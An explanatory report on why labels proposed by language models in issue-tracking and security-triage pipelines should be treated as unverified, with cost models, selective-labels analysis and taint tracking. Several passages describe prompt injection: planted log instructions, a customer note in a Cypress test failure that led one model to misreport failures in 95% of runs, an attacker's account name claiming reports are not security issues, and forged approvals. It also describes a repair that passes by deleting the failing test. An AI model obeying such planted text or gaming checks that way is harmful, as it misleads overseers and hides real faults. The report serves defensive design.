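# Treating model-proposed labels as unverified input in automated pipelines

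## What a model-proposed label is and why it starts as unverified

A model-proposed label is a category, tag, rating or other value that a language model suggests for an item and that no other check has yet confirmed. The items might be support tickets, insurance claims, security alerts, scientific data files or anything else that arrives in quantity and needs sorting. A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to respond to text with more text, suits this work because it handles free-form writing better than hand-written rules do. Its label often goes straight to the next program in an automated pipeline, which may assign work, wake someone up or change a running system based on that one word.

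The rest of this report uses one example, in which the company, reports and figures are all invented. A software company has an issue tracker, a database of reported faults, that receives 10,000 reports a month. A language model proposes five values for each report. If a customer writes that PDF exports have come out blank since Tuesday, the model might propose the values below.

| Field | Proposed value | What a later step could do with it |
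|---|---|---|
| Category | export | count the report in the monthly fault statistics |
| Responsible team | Documents | put the report in that team's queue |
| Severity | high | page the engineer on call |
| Cause | change 8812 | undo that change to the code |
| Confidence | 0.93 | skip human review |

Unlike the first three rows, the fourth is an attribution, meaning a label that names the cause, source, author or approver of something. It is therefore a claim about events outside the report. A model that reads a complaint about blank PDFs can reasonably judge that the complaint concerns exports, but nothing in the complaint shows which of the week's code changes broke them. The confidence figure is also a proposal, because the same model produced it from the same text to rate its other answers.

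### From proposal to action

A label proposed by the model first goes to a gate, which is ordinary code outside the model that accepts the label, rejects it or sends it to review. An accepted label becomes a committed label, which later steps may act on. A label's authority is the set of actions it may trigger without a further check, and it varies a great deal between fields. A wrong value in the category field makes one line of a monthly chart inaccurate, while a wrong value in the cause field takes working code out of service if the tracker undoes changes automatically.

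Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, give this path a compact notation. Processing starts from an accepted state *s⁻*. The model and its tools then work inside a bounded region where results may vary from run to run, and an exit check *G* decides whether the result *y* becomes the next accepted state *s⁺*. The rule for acceptance is

*G* accepts *y* if and only if π(*y*) satisfies *C*,

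where π picks out the properties of the result that later steps use, and *C* is a set of conditions fixed before the run. For the tracker, π keeps the five field values and throws away whatever prose the model wrote around them. *C* might require that the team exist and that the named change went live before the fault appeared. The conditions have to stay where the model cannot rewrite them, because a check loses its independence once the model can alter the criteria for its own output. The proposal is conceptual, as Mandl and colleagues say themselves, and they have not tested it. It supplies a clear vocabulary, and no evidence yet on how many errors a gate would catch.

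Many agents (programs in which a model chooses and carries out its own steps) also run without any gate. *VReAct* (2026), a design for such agents, criticizes having one model pick the action, format it and judge whether the result is acceptable, because no component outside the loop can then reject the output. It proposes a deterministic gate, code that gives the same verdict on the same input, kept separate from an optional second model that acts as judge. The pilot results describe how runs end and don't establish whether the answers get more accurate.

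Whether a value is committed depends on which steps read it, whatever the database column is called. Suppose a developer at the invented company writes proposed severities into the same column as confirmed ones and plans to run the gate overnight. A paging script reads that column every five minutes. By the time the gate runs, the script has already woken people, so the proposals were in effect committed when they were written. Mandl and colleagues use the idea of isolation to make the general point that once other steps can see an intermediate result, they may build on something the check later rejects.

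### Why the label starts without trust

The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a ranked list of security risks for applications built on language models. When OWASP (2026) announced the latest edition, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, recommended "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled". A model-proposed label can be wrong for either reason.

A model's output can be wrong even when no one is attacking the system. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* describes hallucination, in which a model generates fabricated content that seems accurate, as one of the main causes of misinformation, alongside biases in the training data and incomplete information. In one of its scenarios, which involves no attacker, a company's medical chatbot gives patients poor information, patients are harmed, and the company loses in court. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*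 (2026), a security vendor's commentary on the new list, gives a scenario closer to the tracker, in which a coding assistant hallucinates a vulnerability and files a critical ticket, and an on-call engineer spends three hours looking for a fault that does not exist.

Mandl and colleagues note that repeated calls to a model with the same input can produce different results, even under settings meant to make them identical, because of numerical effects and the way servers batch requests. If the same report is labeled "export" on Monday and "permissions" on Thursday, and the tracker allows one correct category per report, at least one of those labels is wrong, but nothing in either label indicates an error.

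It is hard to say how often this does damage. The 2026 list drew on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. According to Invicti, misinformation ranked near the bottom in the practitioners' vote but near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list. This is decent evidence that practitioners underrate plain error relative to other risks. The incident data can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it leaves out cases where the output was fine.

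A model can be fooled because somebody outside the pipeline wrote the text it reads. That text can sway a label even when nobody is trying to trick the model. A customer who writes "URGENT, everyone here is affected" tends to get a higher severity than one who describes the same fault calmly. It is normal for the model to treat that sentence as information, but doing so gives the customer some influence over the severity field.

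Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction. In the tracker, an attached log file could contain an instruction to set severity to critical and assign the report to the Payments team. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* adds that the text need not be visible to people, as long as the model parses it. Injection can also happen without malice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* counts input from legitimate users as well, and a tester could trigger it accidentally by pasting in instructions meant for another tool. The weakness lies in how models take input. Mendhak's *LLM output is malicious user input* makes a comparison with databases, where programming tools can keep the command separate from the data, whereas a language model receives both in one stretch of text. Jason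 Soroko of the security firm Sectigo, quoted by ReversingLabs, concludes that "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero".

Invicti reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of OWASP's top ten on incident counts alone, but that OWASP kept it first because it believed well-funded defences were holding the numbers down. That may be right, but the low count could also mean that many injections went unrecognised. An injected label is easy to miss because a report sent to Payments by a planted sentence looks just like one sent there by an ordinary mistake.

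### Well formed, true, and enough to act on

The checks in later sections test three different things about a label: whether its value is well formed, whether it is true, and whether the evidence justifies letting the pipeline act on it.

Code can check a label's form without knowing anything about the fault. The team must appear on a closed list of permitted values, and the confidence must be a number between 0 and 1. In the blank PDF example, "export" is a permitted category and "Documents" is a real team, so both pass. An engineer on the Documents team then discovers that the exporter works. The customer's account had lost permission to read the files, and the exporter prints an empty page for any file it cannot open. The right category was "permissions" and the right team was Accounts. Mandl and colleagues note that a schema, the machine-readable description of an output's structure,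 may validate that structure without ensuring that the content is correct.

It is easier to overlook that a correct label can still be unverified. A second customer reports that nobody can log in, and adds that a friend at the company blames change 9034. The model proposes change 9034 as the cause. Weeks later, the friend turns out to be right. But when the label arrived, the only support for it was hearsay that the model had repeated, and nobody had tested the login page with and without the change. If the tracker had undone the change on that basis, it would have fixed the fault by luck.

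Relying on a lucky guess is a problem even if the fault is gone, because a gate applies the same rule to every case that looks the same at the time of the decision. Next month another customer's friend will guess wrong, and that report will look exactly like this one, so a rule that accepts this guess will accept that one too.

Whether a pipeline is entitled to act on a label also depends on the action. An unverified label is enough to justify a note in the report that change 9034 may be related, but far from enough to justify undoing the change. A pipeline can also be entitled to act and still be wrong, since even a careful test might point to the wrong change. People who look at an accuracy score can easily confuse whether a label is true with whether the pipeline is entitled to act on it. Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization*,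 audited a medical-data pipeline and found cases where one held without the other.

### What OWASP asks for

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* is a standard source for the idea of treating model output as untrusted input. The entry covers insufficient validation, sanitization and handling of model outputs before they pass to other components. Its first recommendation is to "treat the model as any other user", adopting a zero-trust approach and validating the model's responses before they reach backend functions. Zero trust means that no component is trusted merely because it is inside the system.

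OWASP's reasoning applies directly to labels. It argues that because a prompt can control what the model generates, passing that output along resembles giving users indirect access to additional functions. Customers of the invented company have no direct way to page the on-call engineer. But if a severity of "critical" pages the engineer, and the model derives severity from the customer's own words, the customer can trigger the page indirectly. OWASP lists giving the model privileges beyond those intended for its users among the conditions that make the weakness more damaging.

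The rest of the entry fits labels less well. It recommends encoding output before a browser displays it, sending values to a database separately from the commands that use them, and logging output to reveal unusual patterns. Apart from the logging, these measures mostly guard against output that another program will execute, such as a script or a database command. The word "Documents" is not executable, so it would pass all of them, and the report would still go to the wrong team.

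OWASP distinguishes improper output handling, which concerns outputs before they go downstream, from the broader problem of overreliance, in which users place too much trust in the accuracy and appropriateness of generated content and fail to verify it. OWASP covers overreliance in its misinformation entry, where it recommends cross-checking against trusted external sources, human oversight, and automatic validation of key outputs.

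The division makes sense for a security engineer, because a hostile script and a false statement need different fixes. It fits labels less well, because the definition of overreliance assumes a person who reads and believes the output, while a routing script is written to act on a label without checking it. A pipeline that runs on labels therefore needs both entries, the one on output handling for its rule that model output counts as untrusted input, and the one on misinformation because it covers whether the content is right.

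The 2026 edition brings the two closer. It warns, in a passage Invicti quotes, that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action" once people or programs act on what the model generates. Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh, and improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. Invicti attributes that fall to the growing urgency of the risks ranked above it, and notes that its scope grew.

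### Unverified does not mean probably false

Suppose the invented tracker's model gets the category right for 95% of reports. Of the month's 10,000 categories, 9,500 are then correct and 500 are wrong. Any given category is probably correct, but all 10,000 are unverified because they haven't been checked since the model produced them, and the values alone don't show which 500 are wrong. Calling a label "unverified" doesn't mean it is probably false, a claim that would require measuring the model's error rate.

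Web servers have validated form input for decades. They check postcodes even though nearly everyone types their own correctly. The phrase "malicious user input" in the title of Mendhak's essay is too strong a description of typical model output, but it is reasonable to handle the output that way. He adds that validation need not be onerous, and suggests looking for script code, database commands and harmful keywords. These checks are light, and none of them would catch a label that names the wrong team.

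A label remains unverified even when the model reports high confidence in it. The 0.93 beside the blank-PDF report came from the same reading of the complaint that produced the wrong category, and someone who plants an instruction can request a confidence of 0.99 as easily as a "critical" label. An unverified category can still sensibly decide the order in which a person reviews new reports, as long as the person can see that nobody has checked it. The unverified mark has to stay attached to the label, and it is easily lost. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) documents memory software for AI agents that rewrote a casual, hedged remark as a confident assertion.

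## How a wrong label misroutes work and hides the mistake

Of the 10,000 reports that reach the hypothetical tracker in a month, 200 concern security. The model correctly labels 90% of these, or 180, and sends the other 20 to teams that handle ordinary faults. It also wrongly flags 1% of the remaining 9,800 reports, which adds 98 ordinary reports to the security queue.

| | Sent to the security queue | Sent elsewhere | Total |
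|---|---|---|---|
| Security reports | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Other reports | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The model correctly identifies whether a report concerns security 9,882 times, an accuracy of 98.8%. But one in ten security reports goes to the wrong queue, and 35% of the reports the security team opens belong to other teams.

### A rare class behind a good average

A program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate on the same reports and would miss all 200 security reports. Almost all of the model's accuracy also comes from the 9,702 ordinary reports it did not flag. Recall and precision ignore those reports. Recall is the share of security reports that the model finds, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, here 180 of 278, or 65%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),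 which gives 0.75.

Precision also depends on the mix of incoming reports. The software company Elastic built an agent to sort vulnerability reports from outside researchers. In 2026, submissions jumped because AI meant reports took almost no effort to write, and the proportion worth reading fell. If the same thing happened to the tracker and ordinary reports doubled to 19,600, the unchanged model would raise 196 false flags. Those would make up 52% of the security queue, even though the model's accuracy would rise slightly, to 98.9%.

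People may stop reading a queue like that. In *LLM Security Triage with Deterministic Guardrails*, Mandal describes an alert-sorting system that the security company Aurva runs in production. He warns that a fabricated "malicious" incident erodes trust the first time an investigation finds nothing, and that after the second, users mute the whole feature. He gives no figures for this design concern, but it suggests that 98 false flags could lead people to ignore the 180 correct ones beside them.

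### Errors over several stages

The tracker chooses a category, then a team, a severity and a cause. If each stage is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right for 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of reports. About 1,850 of the 10,000 reports would then have at least one wrong label, although a dashboard would show 95% accuracy for every stage.

In real pipelines, the stages' mistakes are rarely independent, but that may not leave many more reports free of mistakes. The share of reports with no mistakes would be 95% if all four stages failed on the same reports, and 80% if no two failed on the same report, so the independent case is close to the worst one. Clustered mistakes also do more damage to each affected report. In the blank PDF example, the category "export" made Documents the obvious team, and an engineer there would naturally look for the cause among changes to the exporter.

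Early choices can also determine which evidence anyone collects. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, a coding tool. A fall in availability might come from a capacity shortage, a fraud attack, a bad deployment or a badly tuned alarm. The evidence for each is in a different place, and each result determines the next query. In the incident described, the agent ruled out the competing explanations and delivered a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and an engineer made the decision. That division of work is sensible, but if the agent had ruled out the true explanation at the second query, the engineer would have had to repeat part of the search to discover the mistake.

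Mandal's pipeline shows the same trade-off. A model first groups the signals and gives each group one of four treatments. Only one treatment sends the group on to the later steps, and another, "suppress", drops it as noise. Later model calls build a profile of the application, classify the incident and write an explanation for the analyst. Ordinary code stops the explanation from changing the classification, so fluent prose can't turn a routine event into an attack. As a result, a wrong classification comes with an explanation that is consistent with it. Mandal accepts this and says that his checks can't establish truth. He relies on a human reviewer to question the result, but groups suppressed in the first step never reach the reviewer.

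### Why the wrong team may not notice

Suppose one of the 20 misrouted reports comes from a customer who says a link to a PDF still opens after she stopped sharing it. The model labels the report "export", so it goes to the Documents team. An engineer there assumes the link opens an old copy left on a server and leaves the report for next month. A security engineer would have asked who else could open the link, but the report went to people whose job does not include recognising the problem.

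The 98 reports wrongly labeled as security problems go to specialists who can easily see that a misaligned table isn't one, so most corrections come from the security team. If that team sends back 90 of its 98 misrouted reports and the other teams spot 5 of the 20 security reports sent to them, the month's log will contain 95 corrections, 90 of them for false alarms. A manager who reads the log will reasonably conclude that the model flags too many reports, and might raise the threshold for flagging. The log would then show fewer corrections because there would be fewer false alarms, even though more security reports would go to the wrong teams.

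When people notice a misrouted bug report, they reassign it, and software researchers have long counted these reassignments. The older studies predate sorting by language models. *Towards Effective Bug Triage with Software Data Reduction Techniques* (2017) cites a finding that developers reassigned over 37% of bug reports when incoming reports were sorted by hand. *EnHMM* (2021) cites work in which reassigned reports took twice as long to fix on average. Manual sorting was inaccurate enough that a model that misroutes one report in ten might still be an improvement.

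Neither figure directly measures the effect of a wrong label. *EnHMM* lists five reasons for reassignment, including balancing workloads, finding the root cause and settling who owns the fault. Hard faults probably are reassigned more often and take longer to fix, so some of the doubled time would have occurred anyway. The count also depends on how reassignment is defined. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) counts a second assignment as a reassignment, whereas the earlier researchers whose method it adapts required more than two changes and merged any made within five minutes.

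*Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (2022) tracked the length of reassignment chains at the telecoms company Ericsson and compared handling times for reports routed by people and reports routed automatically. These measures are useful for studying delay, but they can't detect the PDF link report because nobody reassigned it. A system that equates "never reassigned" with "correctly routed" would count that report as a success.

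### Error rates in recent routing systems

Published error rates from working systems are scarce. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) describes a production system for Android crashes in which code fixes the order of the steps and calls a language model at chosen points. The system drafts a ticket in about eight minutes, compared with an average of roughly four hours for manual triage, and about 85% of its drafts go to the correct team on the first try. At that rate, the invented tracker would send 1,500 of its 10,000 monthly reports to the wrong team.

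The system finds the owner by matching the crash to a place in the source code, so the 85% does not describe a model choosing freely among teams. If the system finds no match, it flags the crash for manual triage instead of asking the model to guess. The 85% figure counts draft tickets, so it presumably leaves out these unmatched crashes, which are likely to be among the hardest to route.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of models in network and incident operations, cautions against conflating two parts of RCACopilot, a tool for diagnosing incidents. The part that collects diagnostic data has been in production longer than the part that uses a language model to predict an incident's cause. Years of reliable data collection provide little evidence about whether the predicted causes are right.

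Routing also gets harder as the list of destinations grows. In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, Gillespie and Perry (2026) had three leading models route requests using the catalogue of a deployed office assistant, with 110 specialised agents and 584 tools. As the number of agents grew from 10 to 110, F1 on requests that left out details fell by 16 to 23 percentage points. Part of the drop came from failing to bring up the right tool. But even when the researchers guaranteed that it was among the candidates, the best achievable score fell by 10 points because the models confused similar options.

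With the full catalogue, first using a search to narrow the choice to the tools closest in meaning to the request recovered 10 to 11 points. Gillespie and Perry then tested this remedy on 1,435 real requests that people had labelled. It improved performance by 10 to 17 points, although absolute performance was 10 to 15 points lower than in the main test. A company that pilots its tracker with ten teams and tidy sample reports should therefore expect worse results after it adds the other teams and starts taking reports from real customers.

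### Why a closed report sends back no correction

Suppose the tracker also closes any report that the model labels harmless. An engineer at least opens a report sent to the wrong team, but nobody opens a closed one, so nothing reveals that the label was wrong.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, using "label" to mean the true outcome of a case rather than a model's suggestion. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. A judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether that person would return for trial. Because judges choose whom to release, the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample, and an algorithm's results on them may not carry over to the people in jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the same difficulty well beyond criminal justice,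 especially where a decision screens people in or out.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the problem in one line:

*Y* = *Z* × *Y\**

Here *Y\** is the true outcome, *Z* is 1 if somebody observed it and 0 if nobody did, and *Y* = *Z* × *Y\** is what the record shows. For the tracker, *Y\** is 1 when a report describes a real fault. The record is 0 both when an engineer investigates a harmless report (1 × 0) and when the tracker closes a report of a real fault unread (0 × 1). These records are identical unless the tracker also stores *Z*, and if the company trains its next model on *Y* alone, that model will learn that such faults are harmless.

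The gap in the records affects one kind of error more than the other. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a lender that wanted to automate its decisions on small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, the repayment record showed who was right. But there was no repayment record to check when the model would have granted a loan that the officer had refused. Similarly, the tracker's history can show that a proposed new model would close too many reports, but not that the present model already does.

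D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that puts a size on this uncertainty. Suppose a new model would investigate 100 of the reports that the present one closed, and that missing a real fault costs as much as 50 wasted investigations. If all 100 reports are harmless, switching to the new model wastes 100 investigations. If all 100 describe real faults, it saves the equivalent of 5,000. The range between these outcomes is 5,100, and in general its width per report is

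(1 + *ℓ*) × Pr(present model closes, new model would investigate),

where *ℓ* is the cost of a missed fault measured in wasted investigations. The records alone cannot narrow that range without further assumptions.

One partial remedy is contraction, a method from Lakkaraju and colleagues that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It takes the defendants a lenient judge released and has the algorithm detain some of them until it is as strict as another judge, so that their results can be compared. If one model with one threshold closes reports for the whole company, there is no decision-maker who closes fewer reports and whose records could supply the missing outcomes.

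Another common correction gives extra weight to observed cases that resemble the missing ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard adjustments often fail here, even when the data contain everything the decision-maker saw. For example, if the tracker closes every report of a certain kind, there are no observed cases of that kind to weight.

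*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes using consistent agreement among experts to fill in some of the missing outcomes. It tested this approach in simulations modelled on child maltreatment hotlines, where the outcome is known only if a worker takes up the call. The approach gave the best results in every case except its own failure mode. It does not transfer easily to a model that closes reports, because a model can repeat the same misreading thousands of times with perfect consistency.

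An engineer can reopen a closed report and test it, whereas nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A later section therefore recommends auditing a sample of the reports labeled harmless.

Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) reports on customer trials in which software from the vendor Stellar Cyber closed 8,047 security tickets on its own as confident false positives, 64% of its verdicts. It escalated another 1,875 alerts as real threats. The company says that people and the software reached the same verdict 99.7% of the time. If the disagreements were spread evenly, they would affect about 24 of the closed tickets. But the article doesn't say how many closed tickets a person examined, and a missed attack counts as a disagreement only if a person reviews the ticket. Stellar Cyber's spokeswoman said that one missed call "could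 compound into a disastrous incident," and the company keeps a human review step.

Some projects do not let the model apply such labels. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Triage Instructions*, written for the issue tracker of an open-source assistant, let a model apply labels such as "bug" and "documentation" but reserve "duplicate", "invalid", "wontfix" and the medium and low priorities for human judgment. NVIDIA does not mention selective labels, but most of the reserved labels tend to end or postpone work on an issue, after which a mistake is unlikely to surface.

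### A customer's note inside a failed test

Someone trying to manipulate the pipeline might also want a report to disappear quietly. Mikhalev (2026), in *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, built a small system to see what happens when a customer's words reach a model through a test result. In this system, Cypress, an automated testing tool for web applications, runs three tests against a simple page of orders, and two fail. An agent then reads the failures and writes a summary for the team.

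The customer's text reaches the agent through an ordinary test failure. The page should shorten each delivery note to 40 characters, and one test checks that it does. When the check fails, Cypress prints the expected and actual text so that an engineer can compare them. The resulting message has 620 characters, 407 of which are the customer's note. The note begins with a delivery instruction, followed by text addressed to the AI assistant and meant to make it misreport the failure and take actions outside its task.

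Mikhalev ran the experiment 55 times between 8 and 29 November 2026 with three open models, which anyone can download and run. Each performed 165 triages.

| Model | Triages in which it acted on the note | Share of 165 |
|---|---|---|
| Most susceptible | 156 | 95% |
| Second | 12 | 7% |
| Third | 9 | 5% |

The two more resistant models still copied the note into nearly every summary. Copying the note is much less serious than acting on it, but the copied text can reach whatever reads the summary next, possibly another model.

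The surrounding design stopped every attempt. The agent had no credentials for Cypress, for the chat service Slack or for Kubernetes, which runs the system's components. It could read the test run through one controlled channel and post a single message through a separate program, the notifier. But withholding credentials can't prevent every harm. The agent's job requires it to influence the summary, and a summary that omits a failed test could make a blocked release look ready to everyone who reads the chat. Mikhalev's design therefore has the notifier, which is ordinary code, write the facts.

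He rejects filtering the input because a filter strict enough to try separating instructions from data would also remove details the agent needs to explain the failure. He suggests that teams overlook the danger because test output had flowed to dashboards and chat for years without harm, so nobody asked who controlled its wording when a model began reading it too.

These results come from one author's reference system, which he says "runs in production nowhere". Each model triaged the same note 165 times in one set-up, so the results show how reliably each model responded to that note but can't give a general rate of successful attacks. The difference between 156 and 9 is still too large to put down to chance, so a team could change its exposure a great deal just by switching models. Outside experiments, someone has attempted an attack on the triage workflow of the monitoring company Datadog,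 a case that belongs with the checks on a label's form.

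## Deciding what an unchecked label may trigger

A model can propose a harmless display tag and the removal of working code in the same reply. A team therefore needs, before designing any checks, a table that lists each label, every step that reads it, and the worst action a wrong value can cause. The table below is for the invented tracker and assumes that the tracker opens a security review for every report and closes it automatically if the model labels the report "not security".

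| Label | Step that reads it | Worst action if the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Display tag | the report's web page | shows a misleading word beside the title |
| Category | monthly fault statistics | counts the fault in the wrong line of a chart |
| Responsible team | routing script | leaves the report with people who can't recognise the problem |
| Severity: high | paging script | wakes an engineer for nothing |
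| Severity: low | scheduling script | postpones an urgent fault |
| Cause | script that undoes code changes | takes working code out of service |
| Confidence | script that assigns human reviews | lets another wrong label through unreviewed |
| "Not security" | script that closes security reviews | ends the review of a real security hole |

Severity needs two rows because the worst action a label can trigger depends on its value as well as its field. A high confidence value causes harm indirectly, by letting labels skip human review, so it is as dangerous as the most dangerous label that goes unreviewed as a result.

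The middle column is the hardest to fill in. A list based on the design documents would have missed the paging script from the earlier example, which read proposed severities from a column meant for confirmed ones. It is safer to search the code and the database's access records for every program that reads the field.

The last column should also reflect whether anyone can reverse the action. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, catalogue ways the effects of an automated action persist after the decision behind it is withdrawn. In one of their examples, a company withdraws an offer after a supplier has already acted on it. Similarly, if the tracker notifies a customer that her report was not a security matter, reopening the report a week later does not undo whatever she shared in the meantime.

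Often the cheapest remedy is to weaken the action, for example by letting the cause label add a comment but not undo any code.

The table covers only actions that go through a label. A model with its own credentials can do damage without applying a label. *GitLost*, Levi's July 2026 disclosure, describes an issue-handling agent that could read its organization's other repositories, including private ones, which is far more access than labelling needs.

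Chang and Geng (2026) make the same point as a formal assumption in *Mnemosyne*. Their system treats every generated action as an untrusted proposal, and its proofs hold only if the gate that checks proposals is the only route into the committed record. In two pilots, four language models submitted 80 proposals, and the gate committed none that broke its rules. But the guarantee covers only those rules, as Chang and Geng acknowledge, so the gate can't detect a hazard that nobody wrote down.

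### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a label is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong label, and *c* the cost of a check that would catch the error. Acting without a check loses *p* × *L* per label on average, so the check is worth its cost when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

| | Display tag | Closing the security review |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of error, *p* | 10% | 0.2% |
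| Loss from an error, *L* | $5 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss, *p* × *L* | $0.50 | $10 |
| Cost of a check, *c* | $2 | $2 |
| Worth checking? | no | yes |

The 0.2% comes from the previous section, where 20 of the 9,722 reports the model did not flag were security reports. The "not security" label is right far more often than the display tag, but it is the one worth checking because, over a month, checking all 9,722 reports would cost $19,444 and prevent about $100,000 in losses.

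Dividing both sides by *L* gives the error rate above which a check saves money, *c* ÷ *L*. This is 40% for the display tag and 0.04%, or one error in 2,500, for the closure. To justify dropping the closure check to save money, the company would have to show that the model was wrong less often than that.

Real checks also miss errors. If a check catches only a fraction *d* of errors, the condition becomes *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, so a fairly poor check can still be worth its cost when the loss is large. For the closure, the check is worth its cost if it catches more than 20% of errors, since 0.2 × $10 = $2.

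### When someone gains from the error

The rule treats *p* as a frequency that the company can measure on last month's reports and expect to see again next month. That is reasonable when errors come from ambiguous wording or the model's own limits, but not when someone benefits from a particular wrong label, because that person can look for text that produces it.

Suppose an attacker is using a hole in the PDF links to read other customers' files. His account name appears in the access logs that his victims attach to their reports, so he changes it to a sentence telling AI tools that the matter is unrelated to security. If this works on ten reports that the model would otherwise have flagged, the measured error rate rises from 0.2% to 0.3%, which nobody is likely to notice. But those ten reports all concern a hole that someone is exploiting, so the average loss of $5,000 doesn't apply to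 them.

An attacker may also need only one success. Suppose he wants the tracker to undo a security fix, and the model names that fix as the cause in 5% of the reports containing his text. That is roughly the rate at which the most resistant model in Mikhalev's experiment acted on the planted note. If the attempts are independent, 60 reports give him a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

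A low measured error rate is therefore a poor reason to skip the check when an outsider can influence a label and profit from it. The company should assume that the wrong value will eventually arrive, and either limit the label to triggering an action whose consequences it can tolerate or require a check that the outsider's text can't influence. The cost rule still works for display tags, since hardly anyone gains from a misleading one.

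### Adding scrutiny and removing it

As the previous section described, security specialists send back most false alarms, but they never see the reports that the model wrongly labels "not security". A label that removes scrutiny therefore needs stronger checks than one that adds it, even when the model makes both mistakes equally often.

One way to build this in is to let the model raise the level of scrutiny but never lower it. Suppose 0 means "not security" and 1 means "security". Let *r* be the value from a fixed rule, which might return 1 whenever the customer ticks a box marked "security problem", and let *m* be the model's value. The tracker then uses

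final value = max(*r*, *m*).

If the customer ticks the box, the result is 1 whatever the model proposes. This protects only the reports that the rule catches. When *r* is 0, the model's label alone determines the result, so a "not security" label needs another check before the pipeline closes anything based on it.

Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* is a recipe for moderating user posts. A model classifies each post as "safe", "review" or "block", and fixed rules can change the result only to "block". In the recipe's sample run, the model labels a friendly post "safe", but a rule blocks it because it contains an email address. The program keeps the model's original reasoning in the final record, so an auditor can see what the rule overrode.

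*ClawSentry* (2026), a security monitor for agents, applies the same principle between stages of review. Its second stage, which includes a language model, may raise the risk rating from the first. It can lower the rating only with a separately validated clearance tied to that particular event and its effect, and some findings from fixed rules remain in force even with a clearance. The tie to one event matters because a clearance for one harmless report should not apply to the next.

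A proposal can also prevent scrutiny by removing evidence. Chang and Geng point out that a generated repair can most easily appear successful by suppressing the alert or deleting the failing test. Their gate therefore rejects a repair that discards the evidence that prompted it, unless the gate has verified that the problem is gone. Closing a report in the tracker should likewise leave the customer's text and any earlier security flag where a later reviewer can find them.

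Extra scrutiny can also block legitimate tasks, and an attacker can exploit this. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) planted a forged approval in a document that one agent retrieved and another reviewed. The reviewing agent approved none of the unsafe tasks, but it blocked between 49% and 59% of the legitimate ones. Adding a filter that removed forged approvals cut the share of legitimate tasks blocked from 49% to 7%, which suggests that the planted text caused most of the blocking.

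Whether a label adds scrutiny depends on the action it triggers, not its name. In Temporal's sample run, the cautious-sounding "block" rejects a harmless post without anyone looking at it, whereas "review" could send the post to a person. A high severity in the tracker sends a report to an engineer, but too many such reports could keep the engineer from the one that matters. The company might let the model page someone a few times an hour and queue further urgent reports for a person to sort.

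### Integrity, taint and endorsement

Kenneth Biba's integrity model, a computer security theory from the 1970s, ranks information by how far a system can trust it. *SPA* (2026), a security design for language-model agents, states Biba's rule that low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs. Under this rule, a customer's words should not decide which code the tracker removes.

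To enforce the rule, a program has to remember where each value came from. Taint tracking attaches a mark to untrusted data and carries that mark to everything derived from it. Researchers usually call the marks "labels", but "mark" avoids confusion with the labels that the tracker's model proposes. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain the simplest version, which has two marks, T for trusted and U for untrusted. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, then

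mark(*z*) = mark(*x*) ⊔ mark(*y*),

where ⊔ gives T only if both marks are T, and U otherwise. Before an agent calls a tool, code compares the marks on the agent's context and on the tool's inputs with the marks that the tool's policy accepts.

In the blank PDF example, the model reads the company's list of recent code changes, marked T, and the customer's report, marked U. It proposes change 8812 as the cause, and that value is marked U. The tool that undoes changes accepts only T, so code blocks the call or refers it to a person. The tool that adds a comment accepts either mark, so the comment is posted. The value keeps its mark when copied into another field, which also matters when the tracker stores labels.

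The value may look ordinary. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, stresses that unsafe behaviour can arise from influence as well as content. A content filter would pass "Change 8812" because it contains nothing harmful, but an outsider's text may have led the model to choose it.

These marks track outside influence and can't detect ordinary mistakes. If the model misreads the company's own list of changes, with no customer text involved, its wrong answer is still marked T. Taint tracking therefore helps most with deliberate manipulation, where the cost rule fails. The company still needs measured error rates for ordinary mistakes.

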